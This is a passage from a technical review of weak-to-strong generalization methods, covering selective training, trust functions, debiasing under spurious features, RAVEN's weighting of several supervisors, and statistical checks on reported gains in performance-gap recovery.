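| Method | SciQ, GPT-2 | BoolQ, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 46.0 | 3.9 | 21.4 | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 25.8 |
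| Auxiliary confidence loss | 61.0 | −10.8 | 27.5 | 59.4 | 32.9 | 20.9 | 31.8 |
| Product loss | 58.9 | −15.6 | 27.6 | 58.3 | 32.3 | 36.1 | 32.9 |
| Adaptive confidence loss | 32.4 | −8.3 | 2.7 | 60.4 | 26.1 | 9.4 | 20.5 |
| Reverse KL | 48.1 | 5.5 | 30.7 | 50.0 | 33.7 | 31.4 | 33.2 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 53.3 | 3.6 | 21.2 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 25.6 | 32.7 |
| Selective | 64.8 | 14.9 | 35.2 | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 | 45.2 |

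The selective method has the highest PGR in every column. Its accuracy is higher than the next-best method's by between 0.06 points (BoolQ with Qwen-1.8B) and 2.4 points (BoolQ with GPT-2). Among the other methods, only reverse KL beats naive fine-tuning in all six settings, by 0.4 to 2.1 points of accuracy. The average PGRs for reverse KL and the confidence, product and Jensen-Shannon losses are within 1.4 points of each other, which is too close to rank them on three datasets without error bars.

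The comparison is also uneven because only the selective method uses the clean ARC labels. One of the paper's control experiments helps separate the effect of those labels from the effect of selection. The control still trains the P(IK) output on ARC, but uses weak labels for every question in the main task. With the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, average PGR over the three datasets is 27.8% for naive fine-tuning, 42.4% for this control and 52.0% for the full method. The control therefore achieves about 60% of the full method's gain over naive fine-tuning without any selection.

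Clean labels also matter here because these tasks have two classes, so knowing the student's answer and whether it is right reveals the correct answer. Training P(IK) is therefore close to training on the task itself. The paper gives six example questions, each with a proposed answer, and the scores fit this reading. The three high-scoring answers are correct, such as "blood type", and the three low-scoring ones are near misses, such as "acid snow" instead of "acid rain".

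Smoothing alone raised average PGR to 38.3%, which is surprising because smoothing can reverse only near-ties. Softer labels may have helped, or some of the gain may be due to variation between runs.

How well P(IK) works on a new task depends on how similar that task is to the training task. The table gives AUC in percent, where 50 means chance.

| Test questions | P(IK) trained on the same dataset | P(IK) trained on ARC |
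|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 92.1 | 89.3 |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 88.0 | 79.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading) | 85.1 | 79.0 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 73.4 | 63.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69.3 | 47.7 |

A classifier trained on science questions thus does not usefully predict which mathematics problems the student can solve. Transfer from ARC worked fairly well on all three datasets in the main comparison.

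### Predicting which weak labels are correct

*Trust Functions* uses clean labels to train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict when the supervisor is right. The network's input is the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer. To get training data, the researchers run the supervisor on questions with known answers and mark each response as right or wrong. They then use the network to score the weak labels on the target task and train the student on those with the highest scores.

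On chess puzzles with Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, the trust function's AUC rose with the amount of clean data, from 0.76 with 100 labeled puzzles to 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The trust function was trained on about 100,000 labeled MMLU questions for five multiple-choice datasets, and on the MATH training set for competition mathematics.

The main alternative in the experiments is a confidence filter, which keeps the answers the supervisor gives the highest probability. Both filters keep the same number of examples, and the clean-label student trains on that many too. The table shows accuracies in percent, and the PGR calculated from them, for some of the widest gaps in model size.

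| Task and models | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Confidence filter | Trust filter | Clean labels | PGR, confidence | PGR, trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| AIME mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
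| MATH-500, Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 | −0.27 | 0.92 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 0.93 | 1.13 |

PGR overstates the benefit of training when the student starts far above its supervisor. The untrained Qwen3-14B already has a PGR of 0.78 on multiple choice. The paper therefore measures recovery from the untrained student's accuracy, which in this case is 83% for the confidence filter and 101% for the trust filter.

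The trust filter's clearest success is on MATH-500, where it improved the student by more than 5 points, while random weak labels and the confidence filter both made the student worse. On multiple choice, the average over all eight students is 71.8% with random weak labels, 71.9% with the confidence filter, 74.2% with the trust filter and 74.3% with clean labels. When the researchers put five worked examples in the supervisor's prompt before measuring its confidence, the confidence filter's average rose to 73.4%. This change takes much less work than the trust filter and closes over half of the gap between the two filters.

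### How close "near-lossless" comes

The paper describes its results as near-lossless, meaning that students trained on trusted weak labels are statistically indistinguishable from students trained on clean ones. Of the 21 comparisons, the trust filter is significantly better in five and clean labels are significantly better in seven. The other nine show no significant difference, which doesn't prove that the two are equal. The largest shortfalls are on chess with OLMo2, where the 7B and 13B students score 12 and 13 points below those trained on clean labels.

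The clean-label students also had few training examples. On multiple choice, they trained on at most 2,000 clean examples per dataset, while the trust function was trained on about 100,000. None of the baselines trains the student directly on those 100,000 labels. The results therefore support the narrower claim that many clean labels on a related task can partly replace clean labels on the target task, but they don't show that weak supervision works almost as well as clean supervision when clean labels are scarce for every task.

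The trust function may also have been trained on some of the target answers. Its AUC is 0.996 to 1.000 on the training questions of ARC and OpenBookQA, even with OLMo2-1B, which answers only a third of OpenBookQA correctly. On SciQ and SocialIQA, it is 0.69 to 0.85. MMLU has only about 16,000 questions, but its auxiliary training set has about 100,000, taken from other datasets that include ARC and OpenBookQA. If the researchers used that set, they trained the trust function on many of the questions it later scored, which would explain the near-perfect AUCs.

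The advantage over the confidence filter is also larger on the ARC and OpenBookQA datasets. It averages 3.1 points there and 1.0 point on SciQ and SocialIQA. When the confidence filter uses five examples, the advantage on SciQ and SocialIQA is only 0.2 points.

Trust functions fail to transfer to a different kind of task. One trained on chess had an AUC of 0.556 on the multiple-choice questions, little better than chance, compared with 0.921 for one trained on MMLU. A developer would therefore need clean labels in the same format as the target task. Training a general-purpose trust function on about a million next-token predictions also failed.

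The filter also favors easy examples. In the mathematics experiment with Qwen3-1.7B as the supervisor, the easiest problems made up 12% of the pool but 57% of the selected examples, while the share from the two hardest groups fell from 67% to 12%. To measure the effect on chess, the researchers trained students on random weak labels with the same mix of difficulties as the trusted ones. The easier mix raised accuracy by 2.7 points for the 1.7B and 4B students but lowered it by 1.0 for the 8B student and 2.2 for the 14B student. Large students therefore gained from the trust filter even though it selected more easy puzzles.

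Choosing good examples also explains most of the cases where weak labels seem to beat clean ones. On chess, Qwen3-14B reached 39.9% when trained on correct moves for random puzzles and 44.1% when trained on weak labels for trusted puzzles. When trained on the dataset's correct moves for the same trusted puzzles, it reached 43.6%. The remaining difference may be because a puzzle can have more than one good move, so some labels counted as wrong were useful.

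A developer must also decide how many labels to keep. The main multiple-choice experiments used the target task's true answers to set this number, but not to choose the examples. As an alternative, the researchers took 3,000 labeled chess puzzles from the target task and looked for the lowest trust-score cutoff that would keep the error rate below 10% with 90% confidence. For $n$ puzzles above a given cutoff, the upper bound on the error rate is the observed rate plus $\sqrt{\log(1/0.1)/(2n)}$.

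The chosen score kept 16% of the weak labels, and the kept labels had an error rate below 10% on separate data. But the bound holds only for a score fixed in advance, and the researchers had searched 3,000 candidates. After correcting for this search, the margin at the chosen score is 10.4 points, so the bound would exceed 10% even if every kept label were correct.

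## Debiasing when the supervisor relies on a misleading feature

Weighting and filtering methods score each weak label separately. Debiasing methods instead target what the wrong labels have in common. This is often a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it.

A supervisor might, for example, judge an object by its background. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most training images show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land.

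| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A supervisor that looked only at the background would label 4,555 of these 4,795 photographs correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Random errors at the same rate would affect about 3 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but this supervisor would get all 56 wrong. On a test set with four groups of equal size, its accuracy would be 50% overall and zero on the two groups where the bird and background don't match. Researchers therefore report average accuracy together with worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

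### Knowing the groups or inferring them

Some debiasing methods need to know which group each training example belongs to. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average training loss with the loss of the worst group,

$$\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. In ordinary training, the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the examples, so a model can get them all wrong at little cost. Under group DRO, they determine the loss whenever the model does worst on them.

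With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but only 60.0% on the worst group. Group DRO with standard settings raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%. Adding early stopping raised it to 86.0% but lowered average accuracy to 93.2%. Early stopping helped because a large network trained to convergence fits every training example, so almost no loss remains in any group for the method to act on.

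Researchers who know the bias but lack group labels can use product-of-experts training. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) describes this method as combining the main model's probabilities with those of a deliberately biased model, so that examples the biased model already gets right count for less. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that the method reduced agreement with a model given only one of the two sentences from 49.85% to 45.00%, while accuracy fell from 89.30% to 89.10%.

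Other methods infer the bias from a model's errors. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) briefly trains a first model, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. Averaged over four datasets, this closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. Choosing the method's settings still required group labels on a small validation set.

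All these experiments used correct labels, so training on the minority examples could reduce the model's reliance on the misleading feature. A biased supervisor mislabels these examples. Group DRO would also need the true class of every bird to form its groups. If weak labels replaced the true classes, a supervisor that classified birds by background would put the 56 waterbirds on land in the same group as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

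Inferring the bias from a first model's errors runs into a similar problem. Suppose a supervisor correctly labels 96 of the 240 birds on unexpected backgrounds and mislabels 91 of the other 4,555. A first model that had learned to go by the background would disagree with 187 weak labels, of which 96 are correct and 91 are wrong. The second model would then give extra weight to almost as many wrong labels as correct ones. It would not give extra weight to the 144 errors caused by the background, because the first model would make the same errors.

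### Minority shares in two sets of data

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) tested how such a bias passes from supervisor to student. They separately varied the share of minority examples, such as birds on unexpected backgrounds, in the clean data used to train the supervisor ($\eta_\ell$) and in the unlabeled data that the supervisor labels for the student ($\eta_u$).

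Their theory covers regression with linear models on fixed representations. It simplifies considerably when the student has plenty of weak labels and the two models represent the difference between the groups in unrelated ways. Up to a common factor, the errors are then

$$\text{supervisor: } k+m(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2,\qquad \text{student: } 1+m(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the minority share in the test data. The number $k$, which is at least 2, reflects how complicated the supervisor's representation of the groups is, and $m$ measures how far apart the groups are in that representation. The table uses $k=2$, $m=20$ and a balanced test set.

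| Minority share in supervisor's data | Minority share in student's data | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6.05 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.00 | 5.05 |

When the two shares match, the student always does better than its supervisor. When they differ, the gain shrinks and can become a loss, even with unlimited weak labels. Balanced data can therefore hurt a student whose supervisor is biased. It makes the student's error in the second row five times as large as in the first, because the supervisor's labels are most accurate on the mix of examples it trained on, and balanced data contains many more of the examples it labels badly.

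The student's error in this simplified case doesn't depend on $\eta_t$, so it is the same for both groups. Liu, Dong and Lei point out that a student can therefore treat the groups equally and still generalize badly because of its supervisor's bias. If the models represent the groups in similar ways, the student's error does depend on the test mix, and the best value of $\eta_u$ can then differ from $\eta_\ell$.

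The theory describes a milder problem than a supervisor that relies on the background. In the theory, both models can represent the right answer, and the common factor in the errors shrinks to zero as the supervisor gets more clean labels. That supervisor's errors come from having too little data, whereas one that can't tell the birds apart would keep making the same mistakes however many labels it had.

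### Tests on four image datasets

Liu, Dong and Lei then trained classifiers on four image datasets with known biases.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Misleading feature | Original minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | age of a face | gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | cat or dog | indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | one of nine object classes | background | 0% |

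They formed ten pairs from five pretrained vision models (ResNet-18, CLIP, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and MAE). In each pair, the model that was less accurate on the dataset supervised the other. They trained only a classification layer on top of each frozen model and tested on group-balanced data. The gain below is the student's accuracy minus its supervisor's.

| Supervisor's training data | Change in the student's data | Effect on gain in average accuracy | Effect on gain in worst-group accuracy |
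|---|---|---|---|
| balanced | minority share raised from zero | larger in 36 of 40 cases | larger in 29 of 30 |
| original minority share | minority share raised to 50% | smaller in 32 of 40 cases | smaller in 22 of 30 |

ImageNet-9 has no well-defined worst group, so the last column has only 30 cases. The results mostly follow the theory, including the surprising prediction that balanced data reduces the gain from a biased supervisor. Exceptions are more common for that prediction, particularly in worst-group accuracy. A developer who can choose which unlabeled data to collect should therefore consider the composition of the supervisor's training data, rather than simply balancing the student's.

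### Retraining on confident examples

For cases where the two shares don't match, Liu, Dong and Lei propose a second round of training:

1. Train the student on all the weak labels as usual.
2. Keep the fraction $p$ of examples on which its predictions have the lowest entropy.
3. Retrain the student on the weak labels of those examples with generalized cross-entropy.

The table gives the relative improvement in accuracy over ordinary weak-to-strong training, in percent. For example, a 32% improvement would raise a worst-group accuracy of 50% to 66%.

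| Dataset | Balanced supervisor data, average | Balanced supervisor data, worst group | Balanced student data, average | Balanced student data, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 32.2 |
| BFFHQ | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| BG-COCO | 10.5 | 11.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2 | – | 11.2 | – |

In each case, the other model's data had the original minority share. Average accuracy improved in 67 of the 70 comparisons. All three exceptions involved MAE and a biased supervisor with balanced student data.

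On Waterbirds, retraining also did better than the auxiliary confidence loss, mainly in average accuracy. With a biased supervisor, retraining improved average accuracy by 7.7%, compared with only about 2% for the confidence loss. The confidence loss improved worst-group accuracy by about 29%, and retraining improved it only slightly more.

When the supervisor is biased, selecting confident examples improves accuracy more than the robust loss does. Retraining on all the examples instead of the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points across the four datasets, while replacing generalized cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0 points. With a balanced supervisor, the robust loss mattered more, adding 1.0 to 3.5 points.

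The method uses no group labels in training, but the reported gains may depend on information a developer wouldn't have. Liu, Dong and Lei chose $p$ and the robust loss parameter by grid search, and took any validation data they needed from the balanced test set. *Just Train Twice* found group labels essential for tuning its own method and related ones, so retraining might help less if a developer had to choose the settings using only weak labels.

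### What the student's confidence reveals

Retraining can work without group labels because a student that has learned something about both birds and backgrounds is most confident when the two point to the same answer. Liu, Dong and Lei examined the confident examples for two of the model pairs on Waterbirds, BFFHQ and BG-COCO, with a biased supervisor and balanced student data. Almost all came from the majority group, and nearly all had correct weak labels. Selecting them therefore removes many wrong labels and brings the student's data closer to the group mix the supervisor trained on.

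Suppose a supervisor labels 500 birds on expected backgrounds and 500 on unexpected ones. It labels all of the first 500 correctly but only 200 of the others.

| Training data | Labels that match the bird | Labels that match the background |
|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 photographs | 700 | 800 |
| the 400 most confident, all on expected backgrounds | 400 | 400 |

On the full set, the background predicts the weak labels better than the bird does, so training favors the wrong rule. On the selected photographs, both rules fit the labels perfectly, so selection has removed the evidence for judging by the background without adding any evidence against it. The student will judge by the bird only if its pretrained representation makes that rule easier to learn.

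Like small-loss selection, this fails if the student has already learned the supervisor's error. A student that classifies birds by background labels a waterbird on land as a landbird just as confidently as it labels a real landbird there, so the photographs it is confident about could contain as large a share of wrong labels as the full set.

The robust loss, generalized cross-entropy, could make this worse. *Just Train Twice* describes a debiasing method, Learning from Failure, that uses this loss to make its first model more biased on purpose, since the loss favors examples that are easy for the model to fit. Liu, Dong and Lei argue that the loss serves a different function in their method because they apply it to weak labels in a confident subset. That argument depends on most of the subset's labels being correct.

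The theory also doesn't explain some of the gains. With a balanced supervisor and an imbalanced student set, dropping minority examples would widen the gap between the minority shares in the supervisor's and student's data, yet retraining still helped. Liu, Dong and Lei suggest that confident examples show all the relevant features clearly, so the student relies less on any single one. But they break down the confident examples only for the biased supervisor.

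### RAVEN's weights over several supervisors

A supervisor can also become unreliable when the student's data comes from an unfamiliar source, such as a different hospital. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that naive fine-tuning left the student worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. Their method, RAVEN, trains the student on labels from several supervisors and learns, without clean labels, how much weight to give each one.

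If supervisor $i$ predicts probabilities $f_i(x)$ and has weight $\theta_i$, the student's target is $\sum_i\theta_i f_i(x)$. The weights add up to 1. As with the mixed target of the confidence loss, the average loss is a weighted sum,

$$\sum_i\theta_i C_i,\qquad C_i=E\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_i,f)\big],$$

where $C_i$ is the student's loss against supervisor $i$ alone. For each batch, RAVEN takes one gradient step on the student's parameters and one on the weights. With step size $\lambda$, the weight update is

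$$\theta_i\leftarrow\max(\theta_i-\lambda C_i,\;10^{-6}),$$

after which RAVEN divides the weights by their sum. If three supervisors start with equal weights and have losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a step of 0.1 changes their weights to 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. Weight therefore moves towards supervisors that agree with the student, especially if they are also confident.

An untrained student would give this weight to whichever supervisor resembled its random starting classifier. RAVEN therefore begins with easy examples, those on which all supervisors agree, and keeps the weights equal during this phase, which lasts for 10%, 20% or 50% of training. For text classification, RAVEN combines the supervisors' logits instead of their probabilities, and for preference training it combines their reward scores.

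The main experiments used three supervisors that differed only in their random seeds. For images, AlexNet models supervised a DINO vision transformer on animal photos from new cameras (iWildCam), tumor tissue from new hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images from a different period (FMoW). For text, small language models labeled product reviews written by unfamiliar reviewers, or US medical exam questions after training on Indian ones. The table shows accuracy and PGR in percent.

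| Task and student | Supervisor | Naive | Equal weights | RAVEN | Clean labels | PGR, equal weights | PGR, RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, DINO | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Camelyon17, DINO | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 | 17.1 | 21.5 |
| FMoW, DINO | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 | 4.3 | 10.1 |
| Reviews, Llama 8B | 68.2 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 7.0 | 74.6 |
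| Reviews, Qwen 7B | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 29.2 | 85.9 |
| Reviews, Qwen 14B | 66.3 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.7 | 44.8 | 53.6 |
| Medical exams, Meditron 7B | 25.7 | 26.0 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 27.6 | −2.6 | 42.6 |
| Medical exams, Meditron 70B | 25.7 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 36.4 | 3.6 | 19.0 |

Jeon and colleagues summarize RAVEN's advantage under distribution shift as "over 30%". This is the relative increase in PGR over the best alternative method, which was 55% on images, 57% on text and 33% on preference training. The gains in accuracy are much smaller. On images, average PGR rose from 10.4% to 16.1%, or about 2 points of accuracy, which leaves the students more than 30 points below those trained on clean labels. On text, RAVEN beat the best alternative by 0.2 to 2.4 points. In the two preference tasks, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's replies to those from before training 1.3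 and 2.2 points more often.

Much of the improvement over naive fine-tuning comes from using several supervisors. On the image tasks, weighting the supervisors equally raised average PGR from 1.8% to 10.4%. Adaptive weights raised it to 14.3%, and also starting with easy examples raised it to 16.1%. A student trained only on the best of its three supervisors reached 15.0%, but identifying that supervisor requires clean labels.

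RAVEN usually gave the highest weight to the most accurate supervisor. It failed to do so more often when the supervisors' accuracies differed more, which is when the choice of supervisor matters more. The standard deviation of their accuracies averaged 8.4 points in the runs where it failed and 5.2 in the runs where it succeeded.

### When supervisors disagree about the background

A second supervisor that uses different features can make the identification problem easier, because it will disagree with the first on some of the photographs where bird and background conflict. These disagreements show which labels are in doubt, but not which supervisor is right.

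Suppose three supervisors label the same 1,000 photographs, 500 of birds on expected backgrounds and 500 of birds on unexpected ones. Two supervisors go by the background, and the third recognizes the birds. All three label the first 500 correctly, but a majority vote would be wrong on the other 500. RAVEN's easy examples are the first 500, where the background and the bird both predict the label, so the student's pretrained representation largely determines which one it learns to use. The table shows the average losses if the student gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9 and the weak labels are nearly certain.

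| Rule the student has learned | Loss against the supervisor that recognizes birds | Loss against each background supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| judge by the bird | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| judge by the background | 1.20 | 0.11 |

In the first case, RAVEN shifts weight towards the one correct supervisor, even though the other two outvote it. But the background supervisors hold two thirds of the weight when adaptive weighting begins, so the labels initially pull the student towards their answer. RAVEN succeeds only if the weights shift before the student adopts that answer. In the second case, RAVEN gives even more weight to the biased supervisors.

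In their theoretical argument for RAVEN, Jeon and colleagues assume that the supervisors' combined predictions already resemble those of the best supervisor. This is false when most of the supervisors share a bias, so the argument does not cover that harder version of the problem.

If all three supervisors classify by the background, they agree on every photograph. The easy examples then include 500 wrong labels, the three losses are equal, and every weighting produces the same wrong answers. Training supervisors from different random seeds may not prevent this, because they learn from the same data. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that different seeds may not capture the diversity of human annotators.

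They also tried more varied supervisors. With three different architectures, RAVEN's average PGR on the image tasks was 9.7%, against 5.3% for the best alternative. With supervisors trained on different cameras, hospitals or periods, it was 10.5%, against 7.8%. Liu and Alahi's co-supervised learning also specializes its supervisors in this way. Supervisors with different architectures can still learn to rely on the same background if they share training data, whereas one trained on images where waterbirds often appear on land is more likely to learn to recognize the bird itself.

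## Checking whether a reported gain is real

On the image tasks, RAVEN's PGR was 55% higher than the best alternative's, but its accuracy was only about 2 points higher. A reader who sees only one of these figures can easily misjudge the method. The table lists checks for a claimed improvement and the mistake each one catches.

| Check | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Tune naive fine-tuning as carefully as the new method | the gain comes from better settings |
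| Choose settings and stopping points without ground truth | the gain depends on labels a developer wouldn't have |
| Report the accuracy of supervisor, student and ceiling beside PGR | a narrow gap makes a small change look large |
| Use several seeds and paired tests across datasets | the gain is due to chance or to one unusual dataset |
| Test on the supervisor's own errors as well as injected noise | the method corrects only random errors |
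| Report how often the student copies the supervisor's mistakes | the student still learns the systematic errors |
| Compare with training on any clean labels the method uses | the clean labels produce the gain |
| Compare with the student before fine-tuning | fine-tuning made the student worse |
| Test the finished method on new datasets | the method fits only the benchmark |

### Tuning and stopping

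A new method usually has more settings than naive fine-tuning, so its developers try more configurations. If accuracy varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will score about 1.9 points above the average, even when the settings have no effect. In a fair comparison, both methods get the same number of tuning runs, including those that vary the learning rate and training length, and the reported results come from datasets not used for tuning.

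The stopping point needs the same care, since choosing it with ground-truth labels added 15 points of PGR to naive fine-tuning on the 2023 language tasks. The best stopping point can also change with the amount of data. In simulations in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a student trained on 75 weakly labeled examples fitted them perfectly but stayed close to its supervisor's accuracy. With 2,000 examples it eventually overtook its supervisor, and with 20,000 it overtook its supervisor early and then got worse. Accuracy curves for all of training would show whether a method raises the student's best accuracy or only delays its decline.

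EleutherAI used four separate sets of data, which is a good example for other studies to follow. The supervisor trained on the first, with clean labels, and the student trained on the second, with weak labels. EleutherAI used the third, also with weak labels, to decide when to stop training, and the fourth, with clean labels, only for evaluation.

### What one accuracy point is worth

A one-point gain in accuracy raises PGR by 25 points when the supervisor and ceiling accuracies are 4 points apart, but by only 5 points when they are 20 points apart.

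The supervisor's and ceiling's scores are also uncertain. If $P$ is the PGR, $w$ and $c$ are the accuracies of supervisor and ceiling, and the three scores have independent standard errors $\sigma_s$, $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_c$, the standard error of PGR is approximately

$$\frac{1}{c-w}\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+(1-P)^2\sigma_w^2+P^2\sigma_c^2}.$$

The last column of the table assumes a PGR of 0.5 and a standard error of one point for each score, which is the standard error for 80% accuracy on 1,600 test questions. The middle row uses the supervisor and ceiling scores from a comparison in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

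| Supervisor | Ceiling | PGR points per accuracy point | Standard error of PGR, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 90% | 25 | 31 |
| 83.8% | 93.4% | 10 | 13 |
| 70% | 90% | 5 | 6 |

Averaging PGR over datasets can show a gain even when average accuracy falls. Suppose a method gains 2 points of accuracy on a dataset with a 4-point gap and loses 4 points on one with a 20-point gap. PGR rises by 50 points on the first and falls by 20 on the second, so average PGR rises by 15 points while average accuracy falls by 1.

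If a method changes the student before weak-to-strong training, the ceiling model needs the same change. For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student on the text of the dialogues. This step also improved models trained on clean labels, so they applied it to the ceiling model too, and PGR still rose by about 10–20%. Keeping the old ceiling would have made PGR higher. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 66%, the old ceiling 70% and the new one 74%, PGR is 0.60 with the old ceiling and 0.43 with the new one.

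The ceiling is not always an upper limit, either, since some students in *Trust Functions* did better than students trained on clean labels.

### Seeds and paired tests

Testing two methods on the same questions allows a more precise comparison than testing them on separate samples. Suppose a new student model and an old one each get about 80% of 1,000 questions right. If their results are treated as independent samples, the difference has a standard error of 1.8 points. But if only one student is right on just 60 of the questions, the new one on 38 and the old one on 22, then the new student is ahead by 1.6 points with a paired standard error of about 0.8.

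This calculation covers only the choice of test questions. Retraining the same method with a different seed may change the result by more than 1.6 points, so each method needs several runs. A claim about a typical dataset also needs a paired test across datasets that accounts for the size of each difference. EleutherAI's confidence loss did better on 16 of 21 datasets, but tests of this kind gave only weak evidence of a benefit.

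### Separating corrected errors from copied ones

Results on injected noise belong in a separate column, because a method can do well on injected noise without correcting any of the supervisor's own errors. The Hellinger distance, for example, showed an advantage only after researchers flipped extra labels.

Suppose the supervisor is 80% accurate and two methods improve on the same naive baseline. Even with the supervisor's own errors, the two methods can be equally accurate and still differ.

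| Method | Agreement where the supervisor is right | Agreement where it is wrong | Student accuracy | Student accuracy with a 60% supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 95% | 60% | 84% | 73% |
| A | 95% | 40% | 88% | 81% |
| B | 100% | 60% | 88% | 76% |

Method A copies fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than naive fine-tuning does, while Method B copies just as many and gains only by following the supervisor more closely where it is right. If the agreement rates stay the same with a 60% accurate supervisor, A gains 8 points over naive fine-tuning and B gains 3. Only the agreement figures show that A is the more promising method for a benchmark about weak supervision.

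### When the clean labels do the work

Many noisy-label methods use a few clean labels to choose settings. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested how well those labels would work as training data, using eight English-language datasets whose weak labels came mostly from simple rules, such as keyword matches. They compared ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base on the weak labels with four more elaborate methods, which reweighted examples, corrected labels or trained the model on its own predictions.

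When the researchers chose settings with clean validation labels, all five methods beat the weak labels. With weak validation labels, the methods barely beat them and did no better than models with randomly chosen settings. This result only partly carries over to the weak-to-strong benchmark, where students still outperformed their supervisors when weak labels determined when to stop training. But Burns and colleagues had used ground-truth labels to choose other settings, working with smaller models and some of the datasets.

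The clean labels were more useful for training. COSINE, one of the best elaborate methods, beat direct fine-tuning on the clean examples when there were fewer than five per class. With ten per class, fine-tuning with LoRA beat COSINE on three of the four text-classification datasets. On OntoNotes, where the task is to find and classify names in text, fine-tuning needed 400 clean sentences, equal to 0.3% of the weakly labeled data, to overtake COSINE.

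Zhu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the weak labels first and the clean ones afterwards. This matched or beat COSINE and the reweighting method on every dataset, even when those methods were also followed by fine-tuning on the clean labels. With 50 clean examples per class, or 500 sentences on the named-entity recognition tasks, training on weak labels first added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. A paper whose method uses clean labels should therefore include this procedure as a baseline and report how many clean labels alone would match the method.

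The choice of examples with clean labels also mattered. The second round worked best when about half of the clean labels contradicted the weak ones, and considerably worse when more than 70% agreed. If a supervisor is 80% accurate, about 80% of randomly sampled clean labels will agree with it, so a developer might do better by choosing questions on which the student is unsure or disagrees with its supervisor.

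Later methods still depend on clean labels. The selective method of 2025 and the trust functions of 2026 use clean labels from other tasks, which makes it easier to overlook what it takes to obtain them.

### Splitting a labeling budget

A developer who can afford some clean labels has to decide how many to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using the same models EleutherAI had used, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. They priced clean labels at $1 each and weak labels at $0.10 each, and trained the student on weak labels first and clean ones second.

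The table shows the best accuracy for each budget, in percent, averaged over three datasets and three seeds. Most standard deviations are between 1 and 3 points. The last column applies to the basic procedure.

| Budget | Weak, then clean | With confidence loss | With two examples in the prompt | With clean labels for uncertain examples | Best share of weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60 | 59 | 63 | 60 | 100% |
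| $65 | 70 | 69 | 75 | 70 | 100% |
| $257 | 77 | 76 | 77 | 79 | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82 | 82 | 84 | 82 | 30% |
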